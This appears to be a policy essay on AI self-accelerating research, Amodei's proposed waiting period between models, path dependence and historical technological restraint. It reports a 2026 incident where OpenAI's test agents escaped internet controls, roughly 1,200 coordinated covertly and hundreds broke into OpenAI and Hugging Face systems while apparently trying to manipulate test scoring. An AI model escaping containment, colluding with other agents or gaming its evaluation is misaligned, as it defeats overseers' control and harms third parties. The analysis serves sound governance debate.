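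Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, AI had no proven benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. At that rate, each gain would produce a further gain slightly less than 0.6 times as large.

The true figure could be lower, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains and their labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and the newest models may add more per point than older ones did. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026 staff using the best internal model claimed to be about twelve times as productive as without AI, double what they had claimed a few months earlier. If staff were right and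 the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above the older one, the return would have passed 15%. But these claims came partly from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough measurement of Anthropic's overall pace. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

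METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

Anthropic's earlier public figures were lower. Its August risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. System cards, the technical documents Anthropic publishes with its models, later gave at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included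 models that Anthropic had not released. People outside the company could not have seen the doubling themselves, which is a problem for any government that wants to respond to it.

METR's "twice as fast" estimate is less certain than it sounds. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been unusually low, which would make later progress look faster. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading counts more against forecasts of full automation than against METR's estimate, because AI can speed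 up researchers without being able to replace them.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious because publishing the cause of a dangerous acceleration could spread it. But withholding the evidence also means that the public has to trust METR's judgement.

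METR saw no sign that a lack of compute, data or new methods would stop further progress within twelve months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view of these limits had changed several times during the work. The doubling is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, because a loop that returns about half of each gain can double the pace without sustaining itself. But the two results aren't fully independent, since Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR.

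### A waiting period between models

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a "speed limit" for the research loop. Under his proposal, a company could not use a new frontier model to develop more capable ones until 60 to 90 days after training it, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compared the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction under control. The wait would also give people time to study a model before using it to build the next one.

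Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety research is exempt. Amodei said the company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' article of the same title.

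A simple equation gives a rough idea of what a delay does. Suppose all progress comes from AI systems, that r is 1, and that a system can start contributing only after a wait of w years. The rate of progress now then depends on how good the systems were w years ago:

dA/dt = c A(t − w).

Here c is the growth rate there would be without any wait. If A grows steadily at a rate g, the equation becomes

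g = c × exp(−g × w).

When c is 2 a year and there is no wait, A grows by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, each year. A 90-day wait (0.247 years) lowers g to 1.41, so A grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year. The table also shows a much faster loop, where c is 8 a year.

| Waiting period | Yearly growth, c = 2 | Doubling time, c = 2 | Doubling time, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 times | 126 days | 32 days |
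| 14 days | 6.4 times | 136 days | 40 days |
| 60 days | 4.7 times | 163 days | 62 days |
| 90 days | 4.1 times | 179 days | 74 days |

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts for Anthropic or any other company, but they show that a fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one. A 90-day wait lengthens the doubling time by about 40% when c is 2 and more than doubles it when c is 8, which supports the comparison with a control rod.

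A wait also rules out the runaway case that the research equation allows when r is above 1. Progress at any moment would depend only on systems that were at least w years old, so infinitely many doublings could not happen in a finite time, though growth could still keep accelerating.

The equation leaves out people and older AI systems, which can keep improving the next model during the wait. It also leaves out exempt safety work, some of which makes models more capable. If half of the growth came from work the rule didn't cover, a 90-day wait would reduce yearly growth only from 7.4 times to about 5.3 times.

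Companies could also evade the rule by labeling capability research as safety research, using a nearly finished model before the clock starts, or claiming that a new model doesn't advance the frontier. And a 14-day rule would change nothing for a company that would have spent two weeks testing a new model before giving it to researchers anyway.

Real models also arrive one at a time, not in a smooth curve. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If each had advanced the frontier, a 90-day rule would have kept the July model out of research until late September at the earliest, too late to help with most of the work on the next two. Under a 14-day rule, researchers could have used it by mid-August at the latest, in time to help with both.

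Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI objects that the proposed waits are too short. He thinks nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reported. He is right that a fixed wait does not cap growth. How much a wait improves safety depends largely on what people can learn about the model in that time. If a proper study takes 60 days, the model could, under Anthropic's own rule, spend more than six weeks helping to build its successor before the study is finished.

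## Why the timing of an intervention matters

A rule that can change a technology's future if adopted early may change very little ten years later. One reason is path dependence, in which early events fix later outcomes because each step makes further steps of the same kind more likely. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates this with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, to the gauge of the coal tramway where he had gained his experience. His rivals for the contract had proposed a gauge nine and a half inches wider. Later lines copied Stephenson's gauge so that trains could run from one line to another, and more than half of the world's railways now use it, although many engineers would choose a wider one.

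### Balls in an urn

The simplest mathematical model of path dependence is the Pólya urn. In *History Matters*, Hand starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The red share swings widely at first and then settles, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. Nobody can predict where it will settle, since every final share is equally likely.

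The starting balls change those odds. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, explains that with r red and b blue balls at the start, the final red share follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and b. Its average is

r/(r + b).

An urn that starts with one ball of each colour has an expected red share of 50%. Adding two red balls before the first draw raises this to 75%. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, the same increase takes 1,000 red balls (1,500 of 2,000), and adding two raises the expected share only to about 50.1%.

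Early intervention takes few balls in this model, but it is unreliable. Blue still has a one in eight chance of ending up with the majority after the two early red balls, whereas red's final share will almost certainly be within a few points of 75% after the 1,000 late ones.

As Hand notes, one colour drives out the other only if reinforcement is stronger than in the basic urn. Suppose somebody draws three balls each time, puts them back and adds one ball of whichever colour came up more often. When 75% of the balls in a large urn are red, about 84% of the new balls are red too, so red's share keeps rising towards 100%, which is called lock-in.

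In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a market could behave in the same way. He imagined an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. A few chance events, such as a dog running into the road, could decide which side everyone ends up using. Once everyone had settled on a side, small payments to individual drivers would not make them switch.

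In one version of the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Buyers arrive in random order, and each gets a payoff of 10 from their preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. Once A leads by more than 20 buyers, even those who prefer B choose A, and nobody buys B again. A government that gave A ten extra buyers at the start would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 74%. If B already led by 100, ten extra buyers for A would not change the outcome, and the government would have to pay each person who preferred A more than 8 to choose A. The paper adds that buyers' expectations about one another's choices can make lock-in worse.

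### Whether lock-in is common

The economist Paul David made path dependence famous with the QWERTY keyboard. Its designers arranged the letters partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. David argued that the layout survived because schools first taught touch-typing on it. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

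Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence for a far better rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, came from dubious experiments. They put its advantage at 2–6% at most, too little to repay the cost of retraining. Puffert cites a specialist's estimate of about 10%, but agrees that switching probably isn't worthwhile. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won.

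Liebowitz and Margolis argued more generally that people can often foresee a bad outcome and profit by preventing it. The owner of a better technology can sell it below cost until enough people use it, then raise the price. On this view, an inferior technology usually survives only when nobody could have known better or when replacing it would cost more than it saved. They thought nobody had demonstrated a case of avoidable waste.

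Britain's coal wagons come close to being a clear case of avoidable waste. In the early twentieth century, the railways still hauled small, outdated wagons, most of them owned by collieries. Puffert cites research estimating that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law required them to carry those wagons or compensate the owners. The old wagons remained until the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry after the Second World War. Liebowitz and Margolis could still deny that the waste was avoidable, because it is unclear whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble.

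This argument applies fairly well to competition between AI products, since the companies own their models and can afford to lose money while they attract users. It is less reassuring about safety, because a company can earn back what it spends on winning customers but has much less to gain from preventing harm to people who never buy from it.

### How far AI resembles the urn

Several parts of the AI industry reinforce themselves. Programmers write software for the most common chips, which gives the next buyer a reason to choose the same ones. A data centre brings power lines and skilled workers to a site, which makes it easier to build another there. Users build routines around a particular assistant. Investors who have put billions of dollars into one approach want it to succeed and can pay for more research and lobbying.

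However, balls never leave the urn, while chips wear out or become obsolete and companies retire models quickly. A business that rents a model over the internet can sometimes switch to a competitor's by changing a few lines of code. Researchers can also invent a new method, which is like adding a new colour to the urn. As Hand points out, the urn also leaves out strategy, such as cutting prices to gain market share.

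The urn also gains one ball per draw regardless of any intervention, so it models the shares of competing options, not the pace of growth. It therefore supports acting early on the direction of AI development, for example by deciding what kind of safety testing becomes standard before many companies have built their routines around another kind. It gives no reason to prefer an early slowdown to a late one.

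### Momentum and ignorance

Arthur's buyers have no loyalty to the technology they choose, but the historian Thomas Hughes was more interested in people who do. He developed the idea of technological momentum, arguing that a system becomes harder to influence as it acquires specialised equipment, trained staff and people whose careers depend on it.

One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical industry. BASF learned to make ammonia at high pressure before the First World War. Afterwards its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and plant, and turned to making petrol from coal. BASF became part of a larger firm, IG Farben, which had already invested heavily in this process when the price of oil collapsed. In December 1933 the Nazi government agreed to guarantee IG Farben a price for the petrol. Momentum had left the firm with an expensive process and a strong reason to find a customer,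 though it had not forced the firm to make this agreement. Hughes also believed that a system could lose its momentum if conditions changed enough.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well, so regulating every technology immediately doesn't work. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and it has become hard to control.

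Suppose a well-aimed rule would prevent harm worth 20. A rule written today costs 1 but has only a 30% chance of addressing the right danger, so its expected net benefit is 0.3 × 20 − 1, or 5. In five years lawmakers would have a 90% chance of getting it right, but the rule would cost 10, for an expected net benefit of 8. Waiting is better here if little harm happens in the meantime. If the later cost were above 13, acting now would be better. Lawmakers could also pass a rule now that an agency can correct in five years for a further cost of 3, which yields 0.9 × 20 − 4, or 14. Collingridge similarly recommended favouring decisions that people can easily reverse when they turn out to be wrong.

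Amodei uses the dilemma to explain his own record. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. It had already learned from its voluntary safety policy that a company can spend nearly all of its compliance work on a fixed list of requirements and still miss the largest risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, hoping that the evidence would help lawmakers write better rules later.

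This was a reasonable response to ignorance, but the technology can gain momentum while lawmakers learn from the disclosures. Disclosure is a good substitute for early control only if someone acts on the evidence before the technology becomes too hard to control.

### Shocks as openings

An accident can help with both halves of the dilemma, because it reveals a danger and briefly makes control politically easier. Political scientists call such an opening a critical juncture. Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen (2007) define it as a period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period must be short compared with how long its effects last, as when a three-month debate produces rules that last ten years. Their definition doesn't require change, since people may have a real chance to change course and decide against it.

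Congress used the opening created by a disaster to strengthen American drug regulation. A bill to do so had been stuck there since 1933. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. A gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, but a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate four months later. Legislators had proposals to consider when both shocks came, so having a bill ready may help but is not enough.

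The AI industry had a shock of its own in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to test how well its models could hack, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying to manipulate the test's scoring, but warned that the records were incomplete and that it had used other AI agents to help read them.

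Legislators reacted quickly. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Democrats and Republicans also made separate demands for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

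At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. But *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The hack had made the danger more vivid without changing the competitive pressure. In November, Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, still put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at close to zero.

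It is harder to tell how much the incident changed Amodei's mind. By June 2026, a month before it, he had already moved from supporting disclosure to supporting binding rules. He wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block unsafe ones, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. His main evidence was an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that AI could threaten cybersecurity. In September he called for slower progress. The Indian Express reports that he cited both the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build its own successors, so the incident can explain only part of this last change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to pace the development of the most advanced models and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks.

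### Whether the attention lasts

A sceptic would expect all this to fade. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public concern about a problem tends to follow a cycle in which people discover the problem with alarm, learn what they would have to give up to solve it, and lose interest, often before anyone has solved it. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, but Google kept releasing frontier models that autumn and Anthropic kept quickly improving its own.

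But attention had not faded by the end of November. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the hack and at least 80 other alleged incidents. The state claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 cases, but had made only 27 of them public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (Sài Gòn Giải Phóng). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from that month's congressional elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

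The poll is weaker evidence than it looks because it combined AI with data centres, so someone worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer without having heard of Hugging Face. The Democrats won both chambers, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The sceptic was wrong about attention over the first four months, but largely right that releases would continue. A lawsuit may matter more in the long run than the poll or the election, since a case can continue long after the public has lost interest.

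### Slow laws and fast models

Even a legislature that stays interested may act too late. Amodei observes that AI models learned to program well in about four years, while Congress can take several years to act on one subject. In June, he thought even the more ambitious policies under discussion were at least a year behind the technology.

A delay matters more when the technology is changing faster. Suppose a law takes two years to pass. If the capability it covers doubles every year, that capability will be four times as great by the time the law passes, and if it doubles every six months, it will be sixteen times as great. Speeding up AI research therefore makes a legislature less effective, even if it works as fast as before.

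Legislatures can act quickly after a shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which broadly expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But acting quickly leaves less time to find out whether a law addresses the right problem. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, AI agents might be able to create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, agents could gain this ability between March and September 2027, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Lawmakers would have to decide how seriously to take his forecast before they could know whether it was right.

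Legislators can partly solve this by authorizing an agency to update detailed rules, so that they don't need to pass a new law for each generation of models. They give up some control by doing so, and the agency still needs people who understand the technology.

### A shrinking capacity to steer

Waiting makes steering harder because the technology becomes more entrenched. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people may also lose the power to steer. Governments and markets serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the paper argues that it matters more that these institutions need people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers who earn wages. If AI does this work, institutions lose much less by neglecting people.

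Bus drivers can demand better pay because the buses stop without them. If the company automates nine-tenths of its routes, the remaining drivers keep the right to strike, but the company can wait until they give up. Soldiers have similar power because they can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with obedient machines would not need their consent. People can lose this power without any AI system rebelling, as companies and states adopt whatever works better and those that refuse fall behind.

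Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living just as it stopped depending on them for revenue. They compare this to states that live on oil money, which have less need to bargain with taxpayers. They expect limits on AI's role to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the limits would be costly and countries that adopted them might lose ground to others. Even so, they believe intervention is still possible.

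*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to wait before intervening against a gradual loss of human influence to AI. A sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but people could watch a gradual loss happen, understand it better than anyone can today, and use powerful AI to help correct it. The paper also warns that refusing to hand decisions to AI systems that share human aims could be a grave mistake. The argument for waiting is a good reason to work on sudden dangers first, but a less convincing reason to leave gradual ones alone, because the changes that would make the problem visible might also take away people's means of correcting it.

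Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people who see themselves losing influence will organise and resist, and their resistance can slow or redirect the technology. The lawsuits and elections of autumn 2026 fit this view. But they took place while companies still needed workers and governments still needed voters, so we can't infer from them whether resistance would work as well once both depended less on people.

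The comparison with oil states also suggests that the order of events matters. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. Its institutions were strong before the oil money came, which supports building protections before AI produces most of a country's wealth. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it has never fully faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

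## Technologies that were slowed, stopped or redirected

People have often tried to hold back technologies, and the results are the best available evidence on whether they could hold back AI. These cases also let us test the claim by Barnett and colleagues that restraint fails when a technology gives its adopters a large, quick advantage that nothing else provides.

A fair test of the claim should measure each technology's advantages by what people expected at the time. It should also account for other possible explanations for restraint, such as how many people could have built the technology, since each of them has to hold back, and how easily others would notice if somebody didn't. It should include how long the restraint lasted, because a delay of a few months would not contradict the claim.

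### Gene splicing and mirror bacteria

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had combined bacterial genes with the DNA of a virus that can cause tumours in animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be sure his staff were safe.

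In July 1974, after other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. Many scientists objected, but everyone complied. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with 16 journalists watching, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that matched the precautions to the danger. The lowest level of physical containment required only ordinary laboratory practice, while the highest required airlocks and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

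Recombinant DNA promised a large advantage and had no substitute for many purposes, and the scientists at Asilomar did not intend to give it up. The moratorium lasted only seven months, and its purpose was to let the research continue with better safeguards, so Asilomar is not a clear counterexample to the claim. The rules lasted much longer. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that institutions with NIH funding must still follow the guidelines, and that companies without it have done so voluntarily.

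The scientists behind the recombinant DNA moratorium also had unusual advantages. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. There was hardly any industry to object, although Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques during the moratorium. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work. He doubted that the same approach would succeed where people had money at stake or disagreed deeply about values, and frontier AI companies have a great deal of money at stake.

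The fears about recombinant DNA proved greatly overstated. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Some researchers had complained about the drawbacks of caution from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told a 1973 meeting that for the sake of controlling cancer "it behooves us to accept some risk". But in 1975 there were few data to show who was right, and a seven-month pause was a small sacrifice for the chance to prepare in case the pessimists were right.

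Similarly, in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use the right-handed versions. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and it might have few natural predators. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves and stopped. The group thought that nobody would be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade. Researchers have lost little by holding back so far, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without mirror cells. The restraint is less than two years old, so nobody knows whether researchers will still hold back when the experiment becomes easy.

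### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. This is weak evidence against Barnett and colleagues, because any advantage from cloning would take decades to arrive, and people might treat a technology that gave them an advantage next year differently. The method also worked poorly. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists did not clone monkeys the same way until about twenty years later.

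Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so that any descendants inherit the change. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers showed that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

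He Jiankui had needed only a small team, and the public learned of the experiment after the twins were born, so this kind of rule is hard to police. But his experiment was not widely imitated. A Russian biologist announced similar plans in 2019 and is not known to have carried them out. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease have an alternative to editing, since clinics can test their embryos and implant a healthy one. The case fits the claim that substitutes make restraint possible. The restraint may be weakening, though, as American startups began raising money in 2025 for research into editing embryos.

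### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, cites a 1973 forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission that nuclear plants would produce 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomic, and no American plant that began construction after 1978 was finished until 2023.

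As Barnett and colleagues observe, coal and gas could do the same work. France had little fossil fuel of its own and built enough reactors to supply about two-thirds of its electricity, which supports their point. But restraint also helped make the substitutes look better. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, each doubling of total nuclear capacity at first cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction. If that fraction is 20%, a plant costs 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original price after ten doublings. If opposition stops construction after three doublings, the price stays at about 51%, while rival technologies keep getting cheaper. Someone who compared the prices later might conclude that nuclear power had never been worth much.

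Nuclear weapons are a harder test because no conventional weapon can replace them. In 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were about six in 1970, counting Israel, and at most seven in 1975, after India's first test. There are nine today. Kennedy was warning about what would happen if diplomacy failed, not making a neutral forecast, but many experts shared his fear. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and reports that most were abandoned. South Africa went further and dismantled six finished bombs.

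Governments stopped pursuing nuclear weapons for several reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, brought inspections of civilian reactors and fuel. The United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop. It also promised to defend Japan and West Germany, which gave them some of the protection they might otherwise have sought from their own bombs.

A defender of the substitutability claim can count that promise as a substitute. Whether a technology has substitutes would then depend on diplomacy as well as physics, and governments could create them. If the weapons instead had no substitute, dozens of states gave up a large and unique advantage. The defender can still correctly say that neither humanity as a whole nor any great power has forgone nuclear weapons.

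The best chance to put nuclear technology under international control may have come in 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The paper also reports that moments like 1946 can briefly make radical plans politically possible, though most of the plans fail.

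### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 188 member states and no system for checking whether they comply. Imperiale and Casadevall regard it as a success because in fifty years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent.

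Their editorial leaves out the treaty's worst failure. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, ratified it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the laboratory, but the government in Moscow did not admit it until 1992.

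States have largely refrained from using biological weapons, but the treaty banning them did not stop the Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful states, from developing them. Their rare use is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, since an infection can spread to the attacker's own troops. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, before the treaty, partly because it could rely on nuclear weapons instead. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but continued its programme. A good substitute may therefore make restraint easier, but it isn't enough when cheating is hard to detect.

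### Replacing CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

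Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required those countries to stop production almost entirely by 1996, and developing countries to do so by 2010. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and the treaty's members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

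People kept their refrigerators after CFCs were restricted, which supports the substitutability claim, but the good substitutes were partly a result of the restriction. Many were not yet on sale when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Chemical companies had cut back their research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and returned to it when rules became likely again, because the expectation of a ban gave them a market for the replacements.

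Some of the first replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well. Cheating also occurred, but scientists could detect it by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

For AI, the equivalent would be a safer system that did most of the same work. Barnett and colleagues say that tools that only assist people couldn't compete with agents that replace people. But a safer substitute could also be an agent with better controls, and nobody has shown that such an agent would have to be much less useful.

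### Machines and codes that crossed borders

Britain banned the export of many textile machines from 1774 and forbade skilled workers to leave and practise their trades abroad. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 without drawings. By the end of 1790, he and local craftsmen had built a working spinning mill in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last restrictions on machinery in 1843, by which time the United States and several European countries had textile industries.

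The ban may have slowed the spread of the machines, since smuggling them or rebuilding them from memory was slow. But Britain wanted to keep the advantage for itself, not to give up the machines, so the ban's failure shows how hard it is to control who has a technology, which is different from deciding that nobody should have it.

The American government had a similar aim when it treated strong encryption as a weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the rules on exporting munitions held back private use of cryptography until 1996. Companies could generally get permission to export encryption software only if its keys were short. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, which a computer trying two million a second could test in about six days. The same computer would need about 5 × 10^24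 years to test every value of the 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the United States.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years and dropped the matter in 1996 without charging him, so the best-known case doesn't support Barnett and colleagues' statement that the government prosecuted developers. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials recover the keys under legal authority. Few people bought it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way round its system for recovering keys. By 2000 the government had removed most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

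Encryption gave online shops and banks an advantage they could get no other way, and anyone with a computer could copy it. American companies also complained of leakage, in which restrained activity moves to places the restraint doesn't cover, because foreign companies could sell strong products that American companies could not. This case fits the claim well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that nobody can contain a short program once its author has published it.

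### Collections of abandoned technologies

Well-known cases may give a misleading picture, because people remember weapons that exist better than ones nobody built. Maas therefore set out to collect examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. In a forum comment, he reported about 160 candidates, many of which still needed investigation. His published essay includes weather weapons, radioactive "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

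He concludes that restraint has been more common than the interests of the people involved would suggest. He doesn't claim the same would happen with AI. Past restraint was often easier because a project needed many years of work before it earned anything, or because a single institution controlled it. AI companies can sell each model along the way, and several are competing.

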